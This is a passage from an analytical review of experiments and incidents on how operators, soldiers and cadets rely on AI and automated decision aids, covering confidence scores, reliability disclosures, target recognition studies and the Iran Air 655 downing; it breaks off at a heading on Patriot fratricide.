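The main difference from the student experiment may be how often the low-confidence advice was wrong. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. If half the advice came at each level and there were two possible responses, a pilot who accepted all the advice would be right 57% of the time, while one who rejected only the low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time. Some pilots reported rejecting all the low-confidence advice, although this meant rejecting some correct advice.

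Few real systems are likely to offer such an easy gain. If low-confidence advice on a two-way choice is right only 25% of the time, developers who know this can have the software recommend the opposite. That advice would then be right 75% of the time, and the pilot would no longer have a good reason to reject it automatically.

### Ships on a collision course

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested numerical confidence scores in a simulation in which students steered a ship to avoid another. An aid recommended turning left, turning right or not turning. Half of the 56 students also saw the aid's score, which was lower on harder problems. The table covers the 32 problems that required a turn.

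| Problem | Confidence shown | Advice right | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| **Moderate** | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| **Hard** | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

The scores did not significantly change how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the aid. As in the vehicle experiment, even the advice with the lowest scores was right more than half the time. The scores also understated how much the aid's accuracy varied between problems. They ranged over 15 percentage points, while accuracy ranged from 58% on hard problems to 100% on easy ones.

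The scores may have added little to what students already knew. Students received feedback after each problem, and across both groups they followed the advice less on harder problems. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people might rely on an aid more when a problem is difficult.

Explaining the aid's rules beforehand seemed to work better. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the aid took account of a navigation rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. They followed correct advice to turn left, against the rule, 61% of the time, compared with 48% in earlier research with a version of the aid that ignored the rule. The aid had also changed, so the explanation may not account for the whole increase.

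### Telling users where an AI is weak

A confidence score does not show users what kind of case an AI handles badly. In *Beyond Predictions*, a study funded by the US Army Research Office, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried to give users that information. They asked 272 people online to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

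The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, on the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by attributes such as age and education, and gave the AI's accuracy for each group.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
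| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Participants in the last two groups were significantly more accurate than those without AI advice, and slightly more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 80% of the time. They got about one more answer in 40 right than participants who saw only the prediction.

Either number helped only when it accurately indicated whether the AI was right. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight wrong predictions so that four had low scores and four had misleadingly high ones. Participants who saw either number were less likely to follow the AI on the four with low scores, and more likely to follow it on the four with high scores, than people who saw the prediction alone.

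Behzad and colleagues conclude that describing the AI's strengths and weaknesses improved trust calibration slightly more than the confidence score did, but the difference was not statistically significant. A large difference was unlikely, because participants saw a line such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%", which is in effect another confidence score. They never saw the decision tree or learned why the AI did badly on certain people. The researchers had also picked cases in which this accuracy figure and the confidence score were either both above 80% or both below it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether it would help to tell a user, for example, that the AI often misjudges older part-time workers.

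### Documentation or practice before a mission

Operators can also learn an AI's weaknesses before a mission by reading about it or working with it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared these two methods in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, a study of 60 students and staff at an American university, nearly all keen video game players. Each participant flew one aircraft in a surveillance game while a rule-based AI flew another. The pair earned points for identifying targets and their weapons, but an aircraft had to fly within a weapon's range to identify it.

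Twenty participants read a six-page document on how the AI chose its route and what it did well or badly. Another 20 had a practice round with the AI. The rest learned only how to give it commands. All participants then played four rounds of four minutes each.

| Preparation | Average score per round | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 1,287 | 140 |
| Practice with the AI | 1,295 | 253 |
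| Neither | 1,275 | 236 |

The average scores were almost the same, but participants who had read the document or practised gave the AI the dangerous work of identifying weapons more often, especially in the first two rounds. This made sense because the AI's aircraft could withstand more damage. The other participants began to discover the same strategy later.

Readers of the document tended to leave all the risk to the AI. This protected them from very low scores, but many also missed out on very high ones because the AI could not identify every weapon in time by itself. People who had practised were more willing to let it act on its own. Six of the others said they avoided that setting because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment during a real round.

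Either method would be slow for the analyst Tomsett describes, who may have to use an unfamiliar tool immediately. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read, and most participants found the AI's two decision formulas too complex to use during play. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with guided practice and some free experimentation. They did not test that combination or whether people could recognise bad advice, because their game measured only how people divided work with an AI.

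### Follow-up experiments and trained operators

The same laboratory has since tested whether people make better use of reasons they have asked for. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, who could choose between the low and high transparency displays on some missions. The students chose high transparency on only about 40% of these missions, mostly when a mission looked difficult, although choosing it carried no penalty. Having the choice did not improve their decisions.

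These two experiments also did not clearly repeat the 2024 benefit of high transparency. Hits rose again, but overall d-prime did not rise significantly in either experiment. In the second, the benefit appeared only among people who used the displays in the last of three blocks, which suggests that reading the charts well takes practice.

When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with those of four earlier experiments on the same task, high transparency did improve d-prime, speed up decisions and increase trust. It still did not significantly improve correct rejections.

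All these participants were novices with one task, whereas a military operator may be monitoring several vehicles and a radio. The extra workload could make confidence labels more useful, because an operator with no time to check every recommendation needs to know which ones to check first. Participants had a second task in some earlier experiments where graded warnings helped. Tatasciore and colleagues have called for tests with experts in more realistic simulations, but no follow-up of the vehicle experiment with trained operators appears to have been published by December 2026.

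## Target recognition for soldiers and mine hunters

The operators in the vehicle experiment had 25 seconds for each decision. A soldier deciding whether a distant figure is an enemy may have far less, and a mistake can kill a comrade or a civilian. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) cites estimates that the rate of friendly fire in the two world wars was 10 to 15%. Modern weapons may have made the problem worse, because they can reach a target before anyone has identified it. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto argues that tools for identifying targets would also benefit nearby civilians.

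### A rifle aid that shows "friend" or "unknown"

Jamieson and his colleagues studied an aid in which a device on the rifle sends out a laser signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target is "unknown" and could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Bryant (2009) notes in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, that soldiers seem to have difficulty relying on such an aid appropriately.

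Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how often "unknown" means enemy. Participants in a simulation used the aid to tell friend from foe. The aid was always right when it showed "friend", and half the participants learned the true figure for "unknown". Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability themselves, and those who learned the figure trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. Bryant reports the direction of this effect but not its size.

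To judge whether reliance was appropriate, the researchers compared each participant's readiness to shoot with the best possible readiness. Here d-prime measures how well a person tells enemies from friends, and c measures how reluctant the person is to shoot. In signal detection theory, the best c is:

best c = ln[(chance of friend / chance of enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy)] / d-prime

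Suppose a soldier has a d-prime of 2, 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, the rest are friends, and both mistakes are equally bad. The best criterion, c, is ln(0.25) / 2, or −0.69, so the soldier should lean towards shooting. If only 60% are enemies, the best c is −0.20. A soldier who doesn't know the percentage of enemies cannot make this adjustment.

The best c depends on how bad each kind of error is as much as on the probabilities. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best c in the 80% case rises to zero. Researchers could therefore score a participant's reliance on the aid as appropriate even though an army would consider that participant far too quick to shoot.

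Participants who trusted the aid more tended to rely on it more. In a second experiment, though, varying how the aid was activated and how it displayed its answer changed participants' trust but generally not their reliance.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then compared ways of displaying the reliability figure. These included a pie chart and a mesh that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell, each shown either combined with the aid's answer or separately from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display was combined with the answer, perhaps because they could not read the answer without also seeing how reliable it was. They were better at telling enemies from friends with the mesh than with the pie chart.

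Neyedli now leads a project with the defence company Thales and Canadian defence scientists on how operators in command centres use AI. According to Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (2026), her laboratory uses eye tracking to study how people process information on a screen.

### A warning that did not help

Bryant and Smith compared the rifle aid with a handheld map that shows where friendly soldiers are. Twenty-four people each played an infantry soldier in a simulation and tried to shoot only enemies. With either device, they shot fewer friendly soldiers and slightly more enemies than with no device. The map also made them more willing to shoot, whereas with the rifle aid they still leaned towards holding fire.

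In a second experiment, also with 24 people, the researchers delayed the map's updates by 10 seconds. Participants then shot significantly more friends, whether or not they knew about the delay.

This result need not contradict the earlier finding that disclosure helps, because the two disclosures are not equally useful. Soldiers can use the chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy directly in deciding whether to shoot, but a soldier warned about a delay still does not know who is in front of the rifle now. A friend walking at 1.4 metres per second would be 14 metres from the position on the map, and the soldier would have to guess in which direction.

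All these results come from simulations. Bryant's project also planned to study soldiers' decisions in a field exercise, but found no exercise that allowed enough experimental control. Organisers run these exercises for training and are reluctant to change them for research.

### The chance that an alarm is right

Wang and colleagues disclosed the chance that an "unknown" target was an enemy. They could instead have disclosed the aid's hit rate, the share of real threats it flags. The two figures are easy to confuse and can be very different.

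Suppose the rifle aid marks every enemy as "unknown", along with the 20% of friends whose transponders fail. The table shows two patrols that each meet 100 soldiers.

| | Enemies marked "unknown" | Friends marked "unknown" | Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 enemies, 50 friends** | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| **10 enemies, 90 friends** | 10 | 18 | 36% |

The aid's hit rate is 100% on both patrols, and it correctly identifies 80% of friends on both. Yet on the second patrol most "unknown" targets are friends. The general formula is:

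chance that an alarm is right = (hit rate × share of threats) / (hit rate × share of threats + false alarm rate × share of non-threats)

For the second patrol, this gives (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 36%.

People are bad at this calculation in their heads. They may not know how common threats are, or may ignore it. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, suspected that this difficulty was one reason experiments on disclosing an aid's reliability had produced mixed results. An earlier experiment had told participants the hit rate and found no sign of a benefit, while Wang and colleagues had disclosed the more useful figure and found a benefit.

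### The Michigan experiment

Du and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, compared the disclosures directly in an experiment with 60 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while looking for a person in four photographs from the drones. The two tasks were on separate screens, so students had to neglect the flying to check the photographs. A detector sounded "Danger" when it recognised a threat and otherwise stayed silent.

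Each student completed 50 ten-second trials with a less accurate detector and 50 with a more accurate one. Each set of 50 included 15 trials with a threat.

| | Alarm, threat present | Alarm, no threat | Silence, threat present | Silence, no threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Less accurate detector** | 13 | 11 | 2 | 24 |
| **More accurate detector** | 14 | 4 | 1 | 31 |

One group of students learned how often the detector was right overall. Another learned the chance that an alarm was right and the chance that silence was right. The third group learned the share of threats that set off an alarm and the share of safe trials that did not. The next table gives the figures for the less accurate detector first, then the more accurate one. The combined score covers both tasks and has a maximum of 15.

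| What students learned | Figures shown | Accepted silence without checking | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall accuracy** | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 10.6; 12.2 |
| **Chance that an alarm is right, and that silence is right** | 54% and 92%; 78% and 97% | 84%; 91% | 11.0; 12.2 |
| **Share of threats flagged, and share of safe trials left silent** | 87% and 69%; 93% and 89% | 38%; 60% | 9.9; 11.4 |

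Students who were told that the system flagged 69% of threats scored significantly lower than the other two groups. Some may have thought that when the system flagged nothing, it was right only 69% of the time, rather than 92%. They kept leaving the flying task to look at photographs that nearly always contained no threat.

The disclosures did not significantly change how accurately students detected threats or how much they trusted the detector. The right figure helped them decide where to look, which improved their performance on the flying task. This supports the idea that reliability information is more useful to a busy operator than to one who has time to check everything. But every student saw some figure, so the experiment does not show whether any figure was better than none.

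Du and colleagues also conclude that students checked alarms too often. They assume that if an alarm is right 54% of the time, people should accept 54% of alarms without checking. This assumption is doubtful. Every alarm looked the same to a student who had not checked it, so if accepting one without checking was the best choice, accepting all of them was too.

Checking alarms may well have been worthwhile with the less accurate detector. Of its 24 alarms, 11 were false. Reporting a false alarm scored nothing and correctly ignoring it scored 5 points, so a check could gain 2.3 points per alarm on average. But checking also delayed reports of real threats and took time away from flying.

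### Boxes on radar images

An operator searching a large image for a target faces a similar problem when software marks several places at once. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) cites a 1986 experiment that varied the number of false marks on each radar image. Operators designated the target correctly 93% of the time with no false marks, 90% with one and 67% with three, which was the same as with no marks at all. If the software also marked the target each time, only one mark in four was right when there were three false marks.

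See and colleagues ran their own experiment for the US Air Force. Twelve observers looked for a missile launcher in 180 radar images, once without help and once with four boxes that marked possible targets. The boxes made observers more confident, but no faster or more accurate. When all four boxes were in the wrong place, observers did worse than with no boxes. They did best when most of the boxes were over vehicles.

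As with the breast imaging residents, participants' confidence rose more readily than their accuracy. The boxes showed no confidence scores, so nothing on the screen distinguished likely targets from unlikely ones.

### Uncertain identities on maps and in headsets

More recent work for soldiers has tried to make that distinction visible. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compares two ways of displaying an AI system's confidence in the targets it has identified. Both used a digital map like those soldiers share during an operation, with events from a US Army simulation. One version showed the probabilities in a label beside each target, while the other marked the target with a dot that the user had to hover over to see the details.

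The researchers paused the simulation at decision points and assessed how well users understood the situation. Users understood it best with the labels, which let them see all the probabilities without any effort. However, a map with hundreds of targets might be too crowded for labels. The researchers acknowledge that their sample of users was small, and a better understanding of the map does not guarantee a better decision.

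A soldier on foot might see such information through an augmented reality headset, which overlays digital images on the view ahead. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano simulated this in virtual reality. A soldier walked towards the participant, who had to decide quickly from the camouflage pattern whether the soldier was a friend or an enemy. An overlay showed the AI's assessment and its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data.

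People often misread graphics that show probability, so Gardony and colleagues tried newer kinds, including the hypothetical outcome plot, an animation that shows possible outcomes one after another. For a target with a 70% chance of being an enemy, the animation might show "enemy" in seven frames out of ten. The viewer gets a sense of the odds without interpreting a percentage.

Participants were cautious about calling targets enemies when the targets were easy to distinguish, but less cautious when they were far away and hard to make out. Gardony and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted and relied on the AI more when they could see less. More reliance would be sensible if the AI's sensors were better than the soldier's eyes at that distance. But less caution also means more friends shot unless people become better at telling friends from enemies, and the change in caution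 alone cannot show whether they did.

### Mine hunting by sonar

Mine hunters usually have more time than infantry soldiers, but they too search for rare targets in images that are hard to read. A ship or an underwater vehicle sends sound pulses towards the seabed and builds an image from the echoes. A mine on the bottom typically appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound did not reach. The operator looks for such shapes and decides which ones a diver or another vehicle should inspect more closely.

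A missed mine can sink a ship, and every false alarm wastes time. Since most objects on the seabed are not mines, most of a classifier's alarms can be false even if its hit rate is high, just as "unknown" mostly meant friend on the second patrol.

A mine's appearance also depends on its surroundings. On flat sand it stands out, but rippled sand casts rows of shadows, boulders can look much like mines, and mud can partly bury the real ones. A classifier learns whatever separated mines from other objects in its training images. If those images came mainly from flat sand, a strong shadow may have been enough to identify a mine, and the classifier may then flag rocks and ripples elsewhere. It may also miss a half-buried mine that casts hardly any shadow.

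In the webinar *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users*, held at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, Arhant (2024) discusses a related task, using a neural network to divide sonar images into types of seabed. He warns that such networks often fail unexpectedly on abnormal data and proposes checking them with heatmaps and uncertainty estimates, which can help developers find biases and choose which images to add to the training data. He also expects these tools to build users' trust, which is desirable only if the network is reliable.

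Showing sonar operators the probability of a target has not always helped them. In an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), which Du and colleagues summarise, participants had to decide whether simulated sonar returns contained a target. Rings on the display indicated the probability, but they did not seem to make people better at telling targets from noise.

### Showing whether the AI has seen similar images

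Researchers at the University of Waterloo are working with the Atlantic centre of Canada's defence research agency to test a different kind of information. The university's *Exploring Human-Artificial Intelligence Integration in Safety-Critical Domains* describes a study that shows experts details of the AI's confidence, in particular how well its training data represents the image at hand. The experts are radiologists who look for possible cancers on X-rays, and sailors from the Royal Canadian Navy and allied navies who look for mines in sonar images.

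The display follows the principles of ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990 for complex systems such as power plants. An alarm can warn only of a problem that someone anticipated, so they proposed displaying the system's basic constraints to help operators handle unforeseen faults.

In a plant's water tank, for example, the level should rise if more water flows in than out. A display could show the two flows and the water level side by side, drawn so that any mismatch is obvious at a glance. An operator who sees the level falling when it should be rising knows that water is escaping, even if the plant has no alarm for that leak.

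An image classifier is limited partly by the range of its training data. Suppose the AI marks two objects on the seabed as mines, each with a confidence score of 90%. The first lies on flat sand, like thousands of the training images. The second lies among boulders, and the training data contain only a dozen such scenes. The operator has good reason to examine the second object more carefully, despite the equal scores. If the display shows how many similar scenes were in the training data, the operator can see the cause of the uncertainty as well as its size, and can use knowledge of the local seabed to judge whether the gap in the data matters.

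An answer can be wrong even when the image is well represented in the training data. A rock on flat sand can look exactly like a mine, and thousands of similar training images would not settle which it is. An operator who took "well represented" to mean "reliable" could accept such an answer too readily.

The Waterloo researchers expect their display to help experts judge when to follow the AI and when to rely on their own expertise, but the university's description gives no results. Whether it helps will probably depend on how well the experts read the images that the AI knows least about. In the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues, low confidence scores correctly identified doubtful advice, but people's own answers to those questions were even worse than the AI's. A sonar operator may read images of a boulder-covered seabed better than an AI trained on sandy ones, unless the operator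 also learned mainly on sand.

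## West Point cadets advised by AI on identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used an experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point to test whether future officers rely on AI too readily. Some scholars expect the pace of battle to make officers do so, and American commanders already use Maven, software that helps to identify targets. The researchers told participants whether the AI had finished its training. This is much cruder information than the Waterloo display would give a sailor about how well an AI's training covers the image on the screen.

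In May 2025, 236 cadets identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Like the cadets, these people were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

### The task and the advice

Participants had to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. A guide showed them what to look for in the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit, and learned each time whether they were right. They then judged ten partly hidden test aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer for each. On the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not fully check their answer.

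After most answers, a team member offered advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. Participants were told that this adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, with high or low "confidence". A high-confidence adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" on such aircraft, while a low-confidence one was "still undergoing testing".

This statement described the adviser in general and gave no estimate for individual aircraft, unlike the case-by-case labels in the vehicle experiment. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) mistakenly describes the aid as a chatbot with its own confidence indicators.

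### How often people changed their answers

| Adviser | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| **Low confidence** | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| **AI** | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| **Human analyst** | 6.1% | 11.1% |

(The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, without explaining the difference. On either set of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often.)

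Only the cadets responded clearly to the confidence statement, which Kahn and colleagues see as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside the experiment, it makes sense to listen more to a well-tested adviser, but here the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the high-confidence and low-confidence advisers were both right only half the time. Paying attention to the statement therefore could not improve anyone's decisions, as with the random scores in Prinster's chest X-ray experiment.

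The cadets were also about as reluctant to follow a human as to follow an AI. Their lower rate of switching may therefore reflect how they treat advice in general rather than what they know about AI.

Overall, the cadets trusted AI about as much as the public did. They scored 0.61 on a trust questionnaire that runs from 0 to 1, and the public scored 0.59. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but more worried about its dangers, and they were less likely to think AI is more accurate than people.

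### Wrong advice followed and correct advice not followed

To measure automation bias and algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues used the AI's advice on the five easier aircraft.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Switched after wrong advice ("automation bias")** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Did not switch after correct advice ("algorithm aversion")** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

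On these figures, one group of cadets was less than half as likely as the other to follow wrong advice, and the two groups rejected correct advice equally often. But the percentages are hard to interpret because the trials include both correct and wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the trial counts suggest they did not. The 236 cadets each judged five easier aircraft, and four of the nine versions of the experiment involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials (236 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 516 analysed. Advice that was randomly right half the time would contradict only about half of the first answers, so keeping only those trials would have left about 260.

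A separate analysis covers only the trials with wrong advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, it estimates that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both rates are about double those in the table, as expected if half the trials there had correct advice. The cadets still clearly did better than the public, but their error rate was nearer 8% than 4%.

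The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, because Kahn and colleagues defined following the advice as switching to it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse. Someone who identified every aircraft correctly and never switched would score about 50% for aversion, worse than either group.

True aversion depends on how often people's first answers were wrong, which the paper does not report. The next table shows what the counts would mean if first answers had been as accurate as they were during practice, when cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. It also assumes that exactly half the advice was correct.

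| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials with correct advice** | 258 | 796 |
| **First answer already right** | 199 | 414 |
| **First answer wrong** | 59 | 382 |
| **Switched to the right answer** | 29 | 78 |
| **Share of wrong answers corrected** | 49% | 20% |

On these assumptions, cadets would have been much more willing than the public to accept correct advice that contradicted their first answers. The test aircraft were harder than the practice ones, so the real figures are probably different. If only 60% of cadets' first answers were right, for example, their 49% would fall to 28%. The near-identical scores of 44.4% and 45.1% therefore don't show that the two groups were equally averse to AI. They also don't show that aversion was more common than automation bias, which is what Kahn and colleagues conclude.

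Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

### Why training may not be the cause

West Point introduces all its cadets to AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this helped the cadets resist wrong advice. They say they cannot prove it, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

The cadets were much better at the task than the public, who did little better than chance in the practice round, even with unlimited time. People who are guessing have less reason to defend a first answer than people who are usually right. The adjusted comparison allows for practice scores, but these are based on only five aircraft, so they are a rough measure of skill.

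The two surveys were also three years apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since the task had not changed and most people still know little about AI. But they also say that wider use of AI since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with it.

More of the cadets were also men (72%, compared with 43% of the public), and more had an education in science or engineering (59%, compared with 36%). West Point had selected the cadets for admission, and those in the study were volunteers from a single course who received a small amount of course credit for taking part.

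If lessons about AI were the cause, people who knew more about AI should have followed wrong advice less often. In the adjusted comparison, background in AI made no significant difference, but being at West Point did. This suggests that the cause was something else about the cadets, although the questions about AI were brief and may not have captured what the cadets had learned. Randomly giving some cadets a lesson before the task would be a better test.

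Even if training works, other soldiers may not have had it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 members of the public came from the survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right.

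Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They then fitted a curve relating this score to the chance that a person switched answers after AI advice. The estimated chance rose from 20% for people with no background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

The fall is less certain than it sounds. The curve has the form:

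change in log odds of switching = 1.289 × background − 1.547 × background²

Starting from 20% at a background score of 0, this formula gives 25% at 0.42 and 16% at 1. But nobody in the survey scored above 0.9, where the formula gives about 19%. This implies that the best-informed people in the survey switched about as often as those who knew nothing.

The simple averages peak at a score of around 0.2, earlier than the fitted curve. The cadets' average score was 0.41, on a slightly different version of the scale. Kahn and colleagues place them past the peak, on the way to good judgement. That fits the simple averages, but on the fitted curve the cadets would be almost exactly at the peak.

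Some switches are to the right answer, so switching is also not the same as over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn offer more direct evidence on people who had done badly during practice. Among those with little background in AI, about 50% of the switches that followed AI advice corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that knowing more about AI may help people choose when to follow it, though only 25 people in the survey answered both knowledge questions correctly.

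### Australian trainee officers with labelled video

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested AI advice on whether to fire a weapon, a decision that identifying aircraft does not involve. Their study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had 81 participants, all trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, who played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission.

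In each 20-second clip, a stranger approached and produced a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. Participants clicked to shoot or let the clip end. The right decision was to shoot if the stranger had a weapon and hold fire otherwise. Some clips carried labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that names the objects it detects. The labels were correct in a third of the clips, incorrect in a third and absent in the rest.

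The first 54 participants saw clear video. The labels seemed to make no difference, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 people, who might then need more help.

| Label | Right decision, clear video | Right decision, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| **None** | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| **Incorrect** | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these figures to one of its two series of clips, but they match the overall accuracy for both.)

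None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiments were too small to rule out a useful effect. In a rough calculation for the clear video that treats every decision as independent, the effect of correct labels compared with incorrect ones could be anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 11.

Half the AI's labels were wrong, so ignoring them was sensible. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless suggest, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, that participants may have relied on the labels too little. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, and many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. A fairer test would use an AI that is usually right. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend setting its reliability at 80% and suggest also displaying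 its confidence.

Participants made many mistakes that a reliable label could have prevented. In the clear clips, accuracy was 96.1% for holding fire and 68.9% for shooting, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude from this that participants hesitated to shoot. But those figures seem to be the share of each kind of decision that was right, which would mean that participants shot too readily. If half the clips showed a weapon, participants shot about 94% of the armed people and nearly 40% of the unarmed ones. With blurred video, they shot about half of the unarmed people.

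The study's statistical model supports this reading. It estimates that, in one set of conditions with clear video, participants made the right decision 94% of the time when the stranger held a rifle and only 32% when he held a camera. The camera's unusual shape probably made it look like a weapon.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to military practice. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions using a replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

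Less aversion to AI advice is an improvement only if the recommended strikes should be approved. Even if an AI identifies a target correctly, the strike could cause unacceptable harm to civilians, so an officer who rejects the recommendation may be objecting to the strike rather than the algorithm.

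## Aegis, Patriot, Lavender and Maven in use

Investigators of a real operation can find out what trained crews did in real danger, but they can't compare people who saw different displays, as an experiment can. This section covers four systems. Aegis, on American warships, and Patriot, on land, are air defences from the 1980s that follow programmed rules. Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System use AI to propose targets.

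### What Aegis displayed about Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship. The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter.

Aegis tracked aircraft and displayed data about them but could not identify their types, so the crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 had to work out what each one was. Kahn and colleagues cite the downing as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support that description.

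The data were accurate. The table compares what the ship's computers recorded at the moment of firing with what the ship reported afterwards.

| | Ship's computers | Ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| **Speed** | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| **Radio identification** | Civilian code only | Civilian and military codes |

The military code came from a separate device. An operator had pointed it at the aircraft during take-off and did not move it for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew on, the device kept reading signals from the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14. A sailor then checked the flight schedule but did not find the flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this was partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved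 two time zones and the flight was late.

Another crew member labelled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain. Those screens showed position, course and speed but could not show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at each console. Shortly before the captain fired, an operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own readout must have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people convinced of a threat unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it.

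The captain's air defence adviser passed these reports on without checking the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. The captain had known about the aircraft for about 3 minutes 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

The crew under-used correct data, but few of them considered it and rejected it. They believed their colleagues instead of reading a small display, and the first mistake came from trusting an instrument. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have been decisive, because the aircraft was close enough to attack and had not answered any warnings.

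Both admirals wanted altitude information on the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary promised changes to the displays.

### Why Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft

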